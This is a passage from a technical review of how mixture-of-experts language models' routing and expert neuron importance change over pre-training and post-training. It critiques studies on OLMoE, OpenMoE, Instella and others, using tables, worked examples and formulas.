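For each group and layer, they ranked all the expert neurons in the layer (65,536 in OLMoE) and correlated the ranking with the one at the next checkpoint. They then added up the scores within each expert to rank the experts, and correlated those rankings in the same way. OLMoE's 33 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, 16 layers and eleven groups give 5,808 comparisons, and OpenMoE gives 264.

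| Rank correlation | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, neighbouring checkpoints (median) | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| Experts by summed importance, neighbouring checkpoints (median) | 0.990 | 0.916 |
| Neurons, first to last checkpoint (mean) | 0.337 | 0.450 |
| Experts by summed importance, first to last checkpoint (mean) | 0.433 | 0.526 |
| Experts by number of tokens received, first to last checkpoint (mean) | 0.543 | 0.190 |

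The ranking of experts was steadier between neighbouring checkpoints than the ranking of neurons in 99 percent of the OLMoE comparisons and 76 percent of the OpenMoE ones. The OpenMoE result is less uniform than its medians suggest. The lowest tenth of its correlations fell below 0.60 for experts and below 0.67 for neurons.

Expert totals are steadier than neuron scores partly because of arithmetic. An expert's total is the sum of 1,024 neuron scores in OLMoE and 8,192 in OpenMoE, so gains and losses inside the expert partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this in their smaller models by comparing real experts with random groups of neurons, but Zhou and colleagues report no such control. The cancelling hardly matters for their main point, because it is how a stable total can hide changes among the neurons. But without the control, the steadier totals are weak evidence that training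 preserves experts as functional units.

### Change over the whole of pre-training

The small changes between neighbouring checkpoints accumulate. The neuron correlation between OLMoE's first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, and its last, at 5 trillion, was only 0.337.

This correlation is still higher than steady drift would produce. Independent changes at the median rate would leave a correlation of about 0.939^33, or 0.13. Some of the movement between neighbouring checkpoints must therefore reverse later. A researcher who compares only neighbouring checkpoints would overestimate how far an expert's neurons end up from where they started.

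The expert totals also changed substantially over the full run. Their correlation of 0.433 in OLMoE isn't much higher than the neurons' 0.337, so the description of stable experts containing changing neurons fits short intervals much better than long ones. The number of tokens each expert received changed too, particularly in OpenMoE, where the first and last rankings correlate at just 0.190. A low rank correlation can exaggerate changes in load, since small changes can reorder experts with nearly equal shares. Even so, these routes are hard to describe as fixed from the first checkpoint to the last.

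In Muennighoff and colleagues' saturation figures, even the best-settled layers at OLMoE's first checkpoint matched only about 60 percent of their final expert choices. The first-to-last neuron correlation therefore reflects both changes inside the experts and changes in which tokens they received, so it can't show on its own that experts reorganized while their routes stayed settled.

A rank correlation across all neurons also gives the unimportant ones as much weight as the important ones. If tens of thousands of low-scoring neurons swap places, the correlation falls even if the top of the list stays the same. The correlation of 0.337 therefore does not rule out the persistent core that Wang and colleagues found in the same model.

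### The test with nearly stable loads

Zhou and colleagues recognised that neurons might change rank just because the router had redistributed the tokens. To separate the two, they looked for cases in which the ranking of neurons changed a lot but the experts' loads hardly moved. They measured the routing-load shift between checkpoints *a* and *b* as

$$\text{shift}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{e}\left|s_e^a-s_e^b\right|$$

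where *s<sub>e</sub>* is expert *e*'s share of all token assignments in the layer. Suppose four experts each have 25 percent at the first checkpoint and have 30, 20, 25 and 25 percent at the second. The differences add up to 10 points, and half of that is 5 percent. One assignment in twenty would have to move to turn the first distribution into the second.

They selected every comparison with a load shift of at most 5 percent and a neuron correlation below 0.90, both on the full selection text and on each half of it. This gave 240 comparisons in OLMoE and 27 in OpenMoE. On the 64 held-out documents per group, 209 of the 240 and 22 of the 27 met both conditions again. When both halves of the held-out text also had to meet them, 197 comparisons passed in OLMoE and 20 in OpenMoE.

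The combination is real and repeatable, but the test doesn't establish how common it is. The 240 comparisons are 4 percent of OLMoE's total. On the new text, somewhat more than a tenth of all OLMoE comparisons had a neuron correlation below 0.90, so in most cases where the neurons changed this much, either the loads probably also moved by more than 5 percent or the halves of the selection text disagreed. Zhou and colleagues also don't say how many comparisons had nearly stable loads, so readers can't judge how often neurons stay stable when the loads do.

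### Equal loads can hide changed routes

There is a more basic problem with the test, which is that two experts can exchange tokens without any change in their loads. Take a layer in which each token uses one of two experts, and a medical text with four tokens:

| Token | Expert at the earlier checkpoint | Expert at the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| "dose" | 1 | 1 |
| "mg" | 1 | 2 |
| "the" | 2 | 1 |
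| "of" | 2 | 2 |

Each expert processes two tokens at both checkpoints, so the load shift is zero, but half of the tokens have changed experts. In expert 1, a neuron that responds only to "mg" drops from a high score to zero, and a neuron that responds to "the" rises from zero. The ranking of neurons changes even if the weights of both experts stay the same. By the test's criteria, this would count as reorganization under stable routing.

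The load-balancing loss also directly encourages equal loads, so the totals could stay level even if many tokens moved between experts. This is less of a problem for Zhou and colleagues' measure, because they counted loads separately for each group of text, while the loss acts on the training mixture as a whole. If two experts exchanged medical tokens for code tokens, the loads in both groups would shift, so the measure would detect the change and would miss only exchanges within one kind of text.

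The number of such exchanges between neighbouring checkpoints is unknown. In OLMoE's best-settled layers, about 40 percent of the choices at the first checkpoint differ from the final ones. If these changes were spread evenly over 33 intervals, a little over 1 percent of choices would change in each, probably too little to explain a large change in the ranking of neurons. But turnover must be higher in layers that settle more slowly, and it is also higher wherever tokens leave an expert and come back. The change was also not spread evenly. Half of the missing agreement was already made up by 40 percent of the way through pre-training, so the objection is strongest for the early intervals.

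A token-by-token comparison of neighbouring checkpoints would be more informative. *Grouter* (2026) describes making one by feeding the same batch of text to successive checkpoints and calculating the proportion of tokens that went to the same experts. The proportion fluctuated strongly early in training and later became steady. The argument requires this measurement for OLMoE and OpenMoE.

The importance score itself could also be repaired. For each expert, a researcher could keep only the tokens that the router sends it at both checkpoints and leave out the router's weight:

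$$I_i^{e,\,\text{same}}=\left(\sum_{t\in S_e}a_i^e(t)^2\right)^{1/2}\lVert w_i^e\rVert$$

*S<sub>e</sub>* is the set of tokens that go to expert *e* at both checkpoints. Swapping tokens between experts or changing the router's weights could not alter this score. If the ranking of neurons still changed, the change would have to come from the expert's own weights or the vectors from the layers below. Zhou and colleagues did not publish this version.

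### Change within experts and change between them

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether importance moved between neurons of the same expert or from one expert to another. They expressed each neuron's importance as a share of the layer's total and wrote that share as a product, *P* = *m* × *q*. Here *m* is the expert's share of the layer's importance and *q* is the neuron's share of the expert's. The change in *P* then splits exactly into two parts:

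$$\Delta P=\Delta m\,\bar q+\bar m\,\Delta q$$

The bars mark averages over the two checkpoints. The first part is the change from the whole expert gaining or losing importance, and the second is the change from redistribution inside it.

Suppose an expert's share of its layer rises from 10 to 12 percent, while one neuron's share of the expert falls from 50 to 25 percent. The neuron's share of the layer then falls by 2 percentage points, from 5 to 3 percent. The expert's growth contributes +0.75 points (0.02 × 0.375), and the redistribution within the expert contributes −2.75 points (0.11 × −0.25).

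Redistribution inside experts was the larger of the two parts in all 267 selected comparisons. When the researchers summed the absolute sizes of both parts over all neurons, it had a median share of 78 percent in OLMoE and 65 percent in OpenMoE.

The selection favours this result, because the researchers chose comparisons in which the experts' loads barely changed. They also applied the split to Instella's released stages without selecting by load or correlation, and the within-expert part was again usually larger, with a median share between 57 and 71 percent. But two of the highest shares, both about 71 percent, came from the last two steps of post-training, where the neurons barely changed rank and the small changes that did occur had little in common across text samples. So a high within-expert share can come from changes that are mostly specific to the sample.

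The split also doesn't resolve the objection about exchanged tokens. For any single token, the router's choice and weight apply equally to every neuron in the expert, so a uniform change in weight doesn't change their order. But exchanging tokens changes which neurons are active. In the four-token example, much of the resulting change would be redistribution within each expert.

### Rankings also depend on the text

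The ranking of neurons at a single checkpoint depends considerably on the sample of text. In the selected OLMoE comparisons, rankings from two sets of 64 documents in the same domain had a correlation of about 0.845. In OpenMoE, the correlation was about 0.70. Replacing one set of documents with the other changed OLMoE's ranking more than a typical step to the next checkpoint did.

Zhou and colleagues used identical text at both checkpoints, so a difference between the two rankings must come from the model, not from sampling error. But the difference could affect only those 64 documents, which would make it weak evidence of how the model handles medicine or code in general.

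They checked this by comparing the changes themselves across the two sets of documents. The correlation was 0.58 for OLMoE and 0.37 for OpenMoE. They also counted how often a neuron's importance changed in the same direction on both sets, which would happen about half the time if the changes were random. It happened for 71 percent of OLMoE's neurons, and for 89 percent of the 1 percent with the largest changes. In OpenMoE, the figures were 66 and 76 percent.

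These results are the best evidence that the neurons' importance shifts systematically. Most of OLMoE's largest changes hold across different documents, and a researcher could reasonably try to trace them. The small changes that make up most of the list are much less dependable, as are most of the changes in OpenMoE.

### Specialisation by domain stays constant

For each domain, Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25 percent of neurons in every layer, which is 4,096 neurons per layer in OLMoE. They compared the set from one sample of medical text, for example, with the set from another medical sample and with the sets from other domains. The results of these comparisons hardly changed over the same checkpoints.

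At 20 billion tokens, two sets from the same domain shared 70.5 percent of their neurons, and sets from different domains shared 20.8 percent. Sets chosen at random would share 6.25 percent. The difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was 49.7 percentage points at this first checkpoint and stayed between 48.1 and 49.7 for the rest of pre-training. In OpenMoE, the difference was smaller and varied more, between 29.9 and 35.2 points.

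OLMoE's neurons were thus about as specialised at 20 billion tokens as at 5 trillion. The researchers conclude that the degree of specialisation stays constant while which neurons are specialised changes. The constant degree is well supported, but their evidence for turnover is the correlation of 0.337 across the full ranking. That ranking includes all the unimportant neurons, so turnover among the specialised ones could be lower than the correlation suggests. The researchers don't report how many of the code neurons at 20 billion tokens were still code neurons at the end.

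A constant difference could also come more from the router than from the neurons, because neurons in an expert that receives many code tokens will score high on code. In finished models, the team corrected for this by dividing each score by the square root of the number of tokens the expert received. OLMoE's difference fell from 50.7 to 37.7 points, so about a quarter of it came from how often the experts were used. The team also recalculated the scores using only the eight token types that occurred in every sample of every domain, in case the domains differed only in vocabulary. The difference was still 37.4 points, so the same common tokens activate partly different neurons in a medical text and in a program.

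The specialised neurons cluster in certain experts. For each domain, about 17 percent of the experts in the finished OLMoE hold a disproportionate number of the neurons specific to that domain, 72 percent in total. That total ranged from 67 to 73 percent across OLMoE's checkpoints. But a domain could move from one group of experts to another without changing the percentage, so its stability doesn't establish that the experts stayed the same, as anyone who wants to use them as anchors would hope.

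The early onset is convenient for developmental research but also limits it. The specialisation is fully present at the first available checkpoint of all three models, so researchers cannot use these checkpoints to study how it formed.

### Most of the change after pre-training comes with fine-tuning

Post-training moved the rankings much less. Across all its steps, the median neuron correlation was 0.997 in both OLMoE and Instella. But that median combines one step with a clear change and two with almost none:

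| Post-training step | Neurons | Experts by summed importance |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, Base to SFT | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| OLMoE, SFT to DPO | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| OLMoE, DPO to Instruct | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Instella, Base to SFT | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| Instella, SFT to DPO | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Instella, DPO to Think | 0.998 | 0.999 |

In Instella, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the neuron ranking more than either of the two preceding steps, whose mean correlations were 0.917 and 0.930. SFT also changed the routes. The ranking of experts by number of tokens received had a correlation of 0.788 across this step, compared with 0.908 for their summed importance. A reference point that depends on constant routes is therefore least reliable in Instella during SFT, when the model starts to become an assistant.

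Zhou and colleagues conclude that preference optimization largely preserves the structure it inherits. This is a fair description of the rankings, but they compare changes over very different amounts of training. OLMoE's pre-training checkpoints are about 150 billion tokens apart on average, and a stage of post-training usually involves far less text. We should expect less training of any kind to produce less change.

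The choice of text may also hide some of the effect. The researchers gave every checkpoint raw documents, without the markers that separate user and assistant turns. If DPO changes how an expert responds to a user's request for help with a crime, for example, raw exam questions and web text might not reveal it.

### Do routes settle before experts mature?

In *Ban&Pick*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why experts would keep changing after their routes had settled. In their account, the router learns which experts suit which kinds of text early in training, while the experts are still immature and the load-balancing loss prevents any of them from taking too many tokens. The router's choices then stabilize, but the experts keep specializing in whatever they receive for the rest of training. An expert that eventually becomes very good at maths still gets only the share of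 tokens it was assigned when it was immature.

The balancing loss they have in mind is

$$L=\alpha\sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

where *f<sub>i</sub>* is how often the router picks expert *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the average probability it gives that expert, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. An expert with both a high probability and heavy use raises the loss the most, so training pushes its use down even if it is the best expert for the job.

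If this is right, finished models should contain experts that would improve the output if the router used them more. Chen and colleagues looked for such experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token. They removed frequently used maths experts one at a time and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. Most removals had almost no effect, but a few had a large one, and removing expert 18 in layer 9 had the largest. Forcing the router to include that expert let the model solve 5 of 24 maths problems it had previously got wrong.

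They then changed the routing rule so that if one of the few influential experts ranked ninth to sixteenth for a token, it replaced the weakest of the eight chosen experts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 80.7 to 85.3 percent. With 30 problems and five runs, that is seven more correct answers out of 150. Smaller gains appeared on other benchmarks and in three other models.

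These experiments are evidence that routers underuse some experts, but only indirect evidence about timing. The router is trained on all of the training text, so a rule tuned for maths might beat it on maths problems even if the router and the experts had matured together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they observed finished models and lacked the computing resources to repeat pre-training under controlled conditions.

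The claim that routers converge first relies on Muennighoff and colleagues' saturation figures, one of which is wrongly credited to OpenMoE. Those figures show when the routes settled but not when the experts matured. Zhou and colleagues' neuron rankings provide some of the missing evidence, since they changed throughout pre-training. But the same study contradicts another part of the argument, that the experts' usage stays at early levels. In OLMoE, the first and last rankings of experts by number of tokens received correlate at only 0.543.

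A researcher could test the theory on OLMoE's checkpoints by forcing the router to use the influential experts more at each checkpoint and measuring the gain. If the mismatch arises because experts keep changing after their routes settle, the gain should be small at first and increase later in training. If the gain is about the same at every checkpoint where the model can do the task at all, the mismatch probably has another cause.

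Some independent evidence suggests that the fit between router and experts changes late in training. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) used eleven OLMoE checkpoints to compare the router's score for an expert with how strongly the token drives that expert's neurons. An OLMoE neuron's activation is the product of a gate signal and a second signal, each computed from the token's vector. The correlation between the router's score and the strength of the gate signals rose until step 20,000, or roughly 80 billion tokens, while the correlation for the second signal was already near its peak at step 5,000. Both declined after step 20,000 but remained positive to the end of the run. In a model that the team trained and followed from initialization, the correlation between router scores and gate activations also rose early and then fell.

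One would expect the correlation to decline if experts kept developing after the router had settled most of its choices. But it would also decline if the router kept adjusting its scores without changing which experts it selected. Saturation would miss those adjustments because it measures only the selection. The correlation compares the router with the experts, so it can't show which of them changed.

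## The case that routes reflect hidden-state geometry rather than mechanisms

A third position is that a stable route shows only that the token's vector, or hidden state, has kept its position relative to the router's weights, and reveals little about the expert that receives the token. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) argues that because the router is a linear map, tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores, whatever the experts do with them. It concludes that specialization comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, not from the routing mechanism.

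### Similar vectors get similar scores

The router multiplies a token's vector *h* by a matrix *P* to get one score per expert. The scores of tokens *i* and *j* therefore differ by *P*(*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>*). Since *P* can stretch a vector by at most a factor of ‖*P*‖, tokens with nearby vectors get similar scores.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tighten this limit by concentrating on the directions in which token vectors vary most. If Π is the projection onto those directions, then

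$$\lVert Ph_i-Ph_j\rVert\;\le\;\lVert P\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_i-h_j)\rVert+\lVert P(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\rVert$$

The first term is the distance between the tokens along the main directions, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch it. The second term covers all other directions and is small if the main ones capture nearly all the variation.

Suppose the stretching factor is 0.5, two tokens are 0.2 apart and the second term is negligible. Their lists of scores are then at most 0.1 apart. If one token's lowest chosen score exceeds its highest rejected score by more than about 0.14 (0.1 × √2), both tokens must get the same experts. With a smaller gap, their experts can differ.

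The researchers tested the relationship in the middle layer of five pre-trained models, using every pair of tokens in 16 sequences of web text. Tokens with similar vectors had similar scores in all five models, but tokens with different vectors sometimes had similar scores too. Among 100 web texts and 100 mathematical ones, texts with more similar average vectors also used the experts in more similar proportions.

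They describe similar hidden states as both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert usage, which overstates their results. Similarity isn't necessary, since tokens with very different vectors can share experts, and it is only approximately sufficient. When the researchers kept 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in the token vectors, the top expert mostly stayed the same, but more than 40 percent of tokens got a different sixth-ranked expert. Small components of the vector can therefore determine the lower-ranked experts in a route.

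The bound also holds for any linear router, even one with random weights, so it can't show that routes are unrelated to mechanisms. Features are usually directions in the same hidden-state space that the router reads. If one of those directions marks text inside a LaTeX formula, a router row that points along it will send LaTeX tokens to its expert, and the route will reflect both geometry and function. The argument is stronger as a warning against inferring a stable function from a stable route.

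The bound also doesn't explain when routes settle. In Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's tests on gpt-oss-20b, the first layer sent the word "apple" to similar experts in everyday and programming contexts, but later layers sent it to increasingly different ones. In OLMoE and FLAME-MoE, the later layers settled sooner, although one might expect routes that depend mostly on the word itself to settle first.

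### How well people can interpret the routes

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also tested whether texts that people would consider similar use similar experts. They compared how three MoE models routed solutions by 60 models to 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. For each solution, they identified the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 percent of the token assignments. These sets overlapped by only about 60 percent when different models solved the same problem. That was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems, and far lower than the overlap between one model's repeated attempts at the same problem.

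This is a problem for anyone hoping to find an expert on number theory, but less of one for the narrow functions Herbst and colleagues described. If one expert closes LaTeX braces and another completes chemical word endings, notation and writing style should affect expert usage at least as much as the subject of the problem.

In Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, the two prompts in each pair differed in concept, style or language but used nearly identical experts until the model began to answer. Routing then diverged sharply for some pairs but not for others, and the prompts gave no indication of which pairs would diverge.

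The most extreme case was gpt-oss-20b, where an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same experts in the later layers. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10 percent. The error rose much more when the text included an answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the late-layer vectors for a prompt mainly encode the formulaic way the model begins its answers. They did not see comparable overlap in ERNIE-4.5, an instruction-tuned model without the same reasoning format.

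These tests used finished models, so they don't show how the patterns develop, but they show that an expert can seem redundant on one kind of text and matter a great deal on another. A researcher who follows an expert through post-training should therefore test it on the model's own answers as well as on documents and prompts.

### A stable route can hide a changed input

The bound compares two tokens at one checkpoint. To trace a mechanism, a researcher has to compare the same token at two checkpoints, between which the router has changed as well. An expert's score is the dot product of its router row *r<sub>i</sub>* and the token's vector *h*, which depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. If training rotates both by the same rotation *Q*, the score stays the same:

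$$(Qr_i)\cdot(Qh)=r_i^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,h=r_i\cdot h$$

The last step holds because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, so that *Q*<sup>⊤</sup>*Q* is the identity matrix.

The table gives an example of this in an invented model with two-dimensional vectors and two experts, where each token goes to the expert with the higher score. Between the two checkpoints, training rotates the token vectors and the router by about 53 degrees, which turns any vector (*x*, *y*) into (0.6*x* − 0.8*y*, 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*).

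| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Token vector | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Router row for expert 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Router row for expert 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Score of expert 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score of expert 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Signal in a neuron whose weights stay at (1, 0) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Signal in a neuron whose weights rotate from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |

Expert 1 receives the token both times, with the same score. Router saturation and the weight that the router gives the expert would therefore stay the same. But the expert receives a very different vector, so it computes something different unless its own weights have rotated to match.

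Such a rotation can extend through an entire model without affecting its output. *ARO* (2026) gives the conditions for transformers that use RMSNorm, a step that rescales each token's vector to a standard length. The same rotation must apply to the embeddings, the final output map and every matrix in between that takes in or adds to the token vectors. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a feed-forward block still works because the rotation cancels out before the nonlinear step and the output matrix restores it afterwards. The same reasoning applies to MoE layers if the routers and experts are rotated too.

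Some evidence suggests that training rotates token vectors. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares steps 3,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-70m, a small dense model. Without correction for rotation, the match between the two checkpoints in layer 3 had an explained variance of −0.86, which is worse than predicting the average. A fitted rotation raised it to 0.73, so rotation accounted for much of the difference but not all of it.

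However, training may partly constrain the choice of rotation. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that the coordinate axes of different models have an average alignment of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference appeared in all 12 pairs of models but was very small. Neither result shows how far OLMoE's vectors rotate between checkpoints.

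A token's vector can also change while the router stays the same. OLMoE's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, but its router computes only 64 scores. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score changes neither the chosen experts nor their weights, so only the differences between scores matter. At most 63 independent directions can therefore affect the route. The vector could change along the other 1,985 without affecting that layer's routing, but the experts' neurons would still respond.

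Load balancing may determine some of these directions. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show that a simplified version of the balancing loss pushes the router to ignore any component that all tokens share. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, but not in Trinity Mini, which was trained without one. The two models were also trained with different optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

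Zhou and colleagues' importance score uses the length of each neuron's output vector but not its direction, so it stays the same if everything rotates together. The reorganization they found therefore can't be a side effect of a joint rotation.

A sparse autoencoder fitted to one checkpoint has no such protection against rotation of the hidden states, and neither does the test of copying an expert's early weights into the late model. If the late model stops closing LaTeX braces after the swap, the early weights may not fit the rotated hidden states, even if the expert's function hasn't changed. A researcher could estimate the rotation from a fixed set of texts and apply it to the early weights before copying them.

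### Experts that combine unrelated features

Even with constant inputs, an expert could perform several unrelated functions. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) call this superposed specialisation in *RouterInterp*. They hypothesise that an expert serves a collection of narrow features that need not belong to one subject. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert because they seldom interfere with each other.

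To test this, they used sparse autoencoders to split the token vectors of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b into features. For each expert, they estimated how much each feature raised the expert's score relative to the score needed for selection. They then took the 20 features with the highest estimates, had a language model describe each one, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

An expert on a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters. Experts' features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. One expert's features included C/C++ preprocessor directives as well as spices and herbs. Experts are therefore more coherent than random sets of features, but most are far from covering a single subject.

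The method may exaggerate the mixture because it assigns each feature to only one expert, although OLMoE sends each token to eight. If several experts share a subject, the method divides its features among them and fills the rest of each expert's list with less typical ones. The clusters also group features by meaning rather than computation, so an expert that handles the ends of lists in both recipes and computer code would seem to have two unrelated jobs. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by what they mean or by the processing they need.

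Their results seem to conflict with the short labels that Herbst and colleagues wrote for experts. Lasy and colleagues tested how well different descriptions predict when the router will select an expert. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. In OLMoE, descriptions built from many features scored 0.60, a list of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.34, and Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.31.

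Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most of their labels, but on an easier test. Half of their examples were positive, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.67, compared with 0.26 in the later test. Their labels also describe the text on which an expert has its largest output, whereas Lasy and colleagues describe all the text for which the router selects it. The router could select an expert for many kinds of token even if the expert contributes much to only one of them.

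This matters for tracing because, if OLMoE's expert for LaTeX braces also handles tokens from recipes, a change in the overall ranking of its neurons could come from either kind of token. Testing the expert only on LaTeX passages reduces the problem. Lasy and colleagues leave tracking routes through training to future work, so it is unknown how early these mixtures form or how long they last.

They also found that routes depend on context more in some models than in others. In layer 11 of OLMoE, a predictor given only the current token scored 0.56, compared with 0.74 for one that used autoencoder features. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute the token-based routes in OpenMoE to insufficient training. That explanation fits OLMoE less well, because the current token still predicts its routes fairly well after about 5 trillion tokens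 of training.

### Routers and experts learn from the same vectors

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, by Ahrac and colleagues, disputes the view that routing is separate from what experts compute. It argues that training ties the two together because each router row learns from the same tokens as its expert.

Suppose the router sends a token with vector *x* to expert *i*. The expert's score is the dot product of *x* and the router row *r<sub>i</sub>*, and each neuron's input signal is the dot product of *x* and the neuron's input weights *w<sub>i,k</sub>*. When training calculates how to change either set of weights to reduce the loss *L*, the result is a multiple of *x* in both cases:

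$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}=\gamma_i\,x\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{i,k}}=\delta_{i,k}\,x$$

The numbers *γ<sub>i</sub>* and *δ<sub>i,k</sub>* depend on how the expert affected the prediction. If *x* is (2, 1), one update might move the router row by (0.02, 0.01) and a neuron's weights by (0.06, 0.03). Over millions of tokens, the router row and the neuron's weights each accumulate a weighted sum of the vectors the expert has processed. A token whose vector resembles those should then get a high score from the router and produce strong signals in the expert.

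The argument makes alignment likely but doesn't guarantee it. The two numbers can have opposite signs, and then the router row moves towards *x* while the neuron's weights move away from it. Ahrac and colleagues also acknowledge that AdamW, a widely used optimizer, changes the direction of the updates by rescaling each coordinate separately.

They also assume that the prediction loss updates only the rows of selected experts. In OLMoE, the softmax covers all 64 experts, so an unselected expert's score still affects the weights given to the selected ones, and the loss updates its row too. The rows are therefore less specific to their own experts' tokens than the simplest version of the argument implies.

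To test the prediction, the researchers measured the total strength of each expert's two input signals, the gate signal and the signal it multiplies, in three models using 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In all three, selected experts with higher router scores had stronger signals. The table gives the average difference in signal strength between selected and unselected experts on the same tokens, in standard deviations.

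| Model | Gate signal | Layers with a positive difference | Second signal | Layers with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 | 16 of 16 | +0.292 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 | 48 of 48 | −0.014 | 13 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 | 22 of 40 | +0.281 | 39 of 40 |

The relationship is consistent in OLMoE, which has the best checkpoint record. In each of the other two models, it nearly disappears for one of the signals. A researcher would therefore need to check for the relationship in a new model before relying on it.

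Another experiment tested whether experts use the information in the router's direction. In one layer at a time, it held OLMoE's routes and router weights fixed and removed the part of each expert's input that lay along its router row. For comparison, it also removed parts along 32 other directions derived from the expert's weights. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing the median alternative. In layer 13, removing the router's direction slightly improved the predictions.

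This shows that the router's direction usually matters to the computation as well as to the selection. But the router selects tokens partly because their vectors have a large component along that direction, so removing that component may take away more of the input than removing one of the alternatives. That would do more damage even without any special coupling. A fairer comparison would remove components of equal size.

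### Load balancing and a router without learned weights

Ahrac and colleagues argue that the usual load-balancing loss breaks the coupling, because it updates every router row on every token, whichever experts the router has selected. They trained two models with about a billion parameters from the same starting weights. One used the balancing loss, and the other kept the load even by adjusting a number added to each expert's score. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two rows point in the same direction.)

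Two router rows could be nearly parallel while the small difference between them still separates tokens reliably. A component common to every row adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect which experts are chosen. The model with the balancing loss also had a penalty on the size of the scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

The team also trained a model whose router had no learned weights. This router represented each expert by a running average of the vectors the expert had recently received. It sent each token to the experts whose averages were closest in direction to the token's own vector, with an adjustment to keep the load even across experts. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.40 on the training data, compared with 15.01 for the best learned router. The increase in error was larger for rare tokens and for tokens near the boundary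 between experts.

Ahrac and colleagues take this as evidence that learned routers largely summarise the tokens their experts process, but it supports the geometric account at least as well. The averages contain no direct information about what an expert computes, yet they route tokens almost as effectively as learned weights. An old vector's influence on the average halves after about 69 updates in a run of 21,000 steps, so the averages would also follow a gradual rotation of the token vectors. Routes could then stay the same while every expert's input rotated.

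### What the coupling offers someone who wants an anchor

If the token vectors rotate as in the two-dimensional example, the coupling causes later updates to push both the router rows and the neurons' input weights along the new directions. This makes the expert more likely to adapt to the rotated inputs than to keep weights that no longer fit them. In OLMoE, a settled route is therefore some evidence that the expert still responds strongly to the same tokens.

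The experiments measured only the combined strength (the Euclidean norm) of an expert's signals, so the result is not evidence that the same neurons respond. Two neurons with signals of 3 and 4 have a combined strength of 5, and it stays 5 if they swap signals. The kind of internal reorganization that Zhou and colleagues report could therefore happen without changing this measure.

The gradient argument also applies only to a neuron's input weights. Updates to its output vector follow the error signal passed back to the layer, not the direction of the token's vector. So an expert could keep responding to "Tuesday" with the same neurons at the same strength while changing what it adds to the prediction.

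## Whether routes are settled enough, and why studies of the same checkpoints disagree

Published stability figures for OLMoE range from 0.34 to 0.97. Most of that range comes from differences in what researchers compared and how far apart the checkpoints were. The 0.97 measures the stability of how importance is spread over the model's 16 layers, while the 0.34 measures the stability of neuron rankings between the start and end of pre-training. Whether routes are settled enough to serve as anchors therefore depends on which level of the model a researcher studies and how much of training she wants to cover.

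### Three measures of stable routing

| Measure | What it compares | Available during a live run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router saturation | A token's experts at one checkpoint and at the last one | No | Tokens that leave an expert and later return |
| Consecutive-checkpoint stability | A token's top expert at two neighbouring checkpoints | Yes | Slow drift over many checkpoints |
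| Routing-load shift | Each expert's share of the tokens at two checkpoints | Yes | Exchanges of tokens between experts |

Computing saturation requires the final checkpoint, so it can't be done while a model is still training. The saturation curve is also easy to misread because it always reaches 100 percent at the last checkpoint. It would rise even if the router's choices kept changing at a constant rate.

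In OLMoE's best-settled layers, Muennighoff and colleagues found about 60 percent agreement at step 5,000 and about 80 percent at 40 percent of pre-training. If turnover had continued at a constant rate after step 5,000, a rough calculation that allows for chance matches puts agreement at the second point at about 73 percent. Turnover therefore slowed, but only moderately. The share of the assignment already in place at step 5,000 is stronger evidence for early settling than this slowdown.

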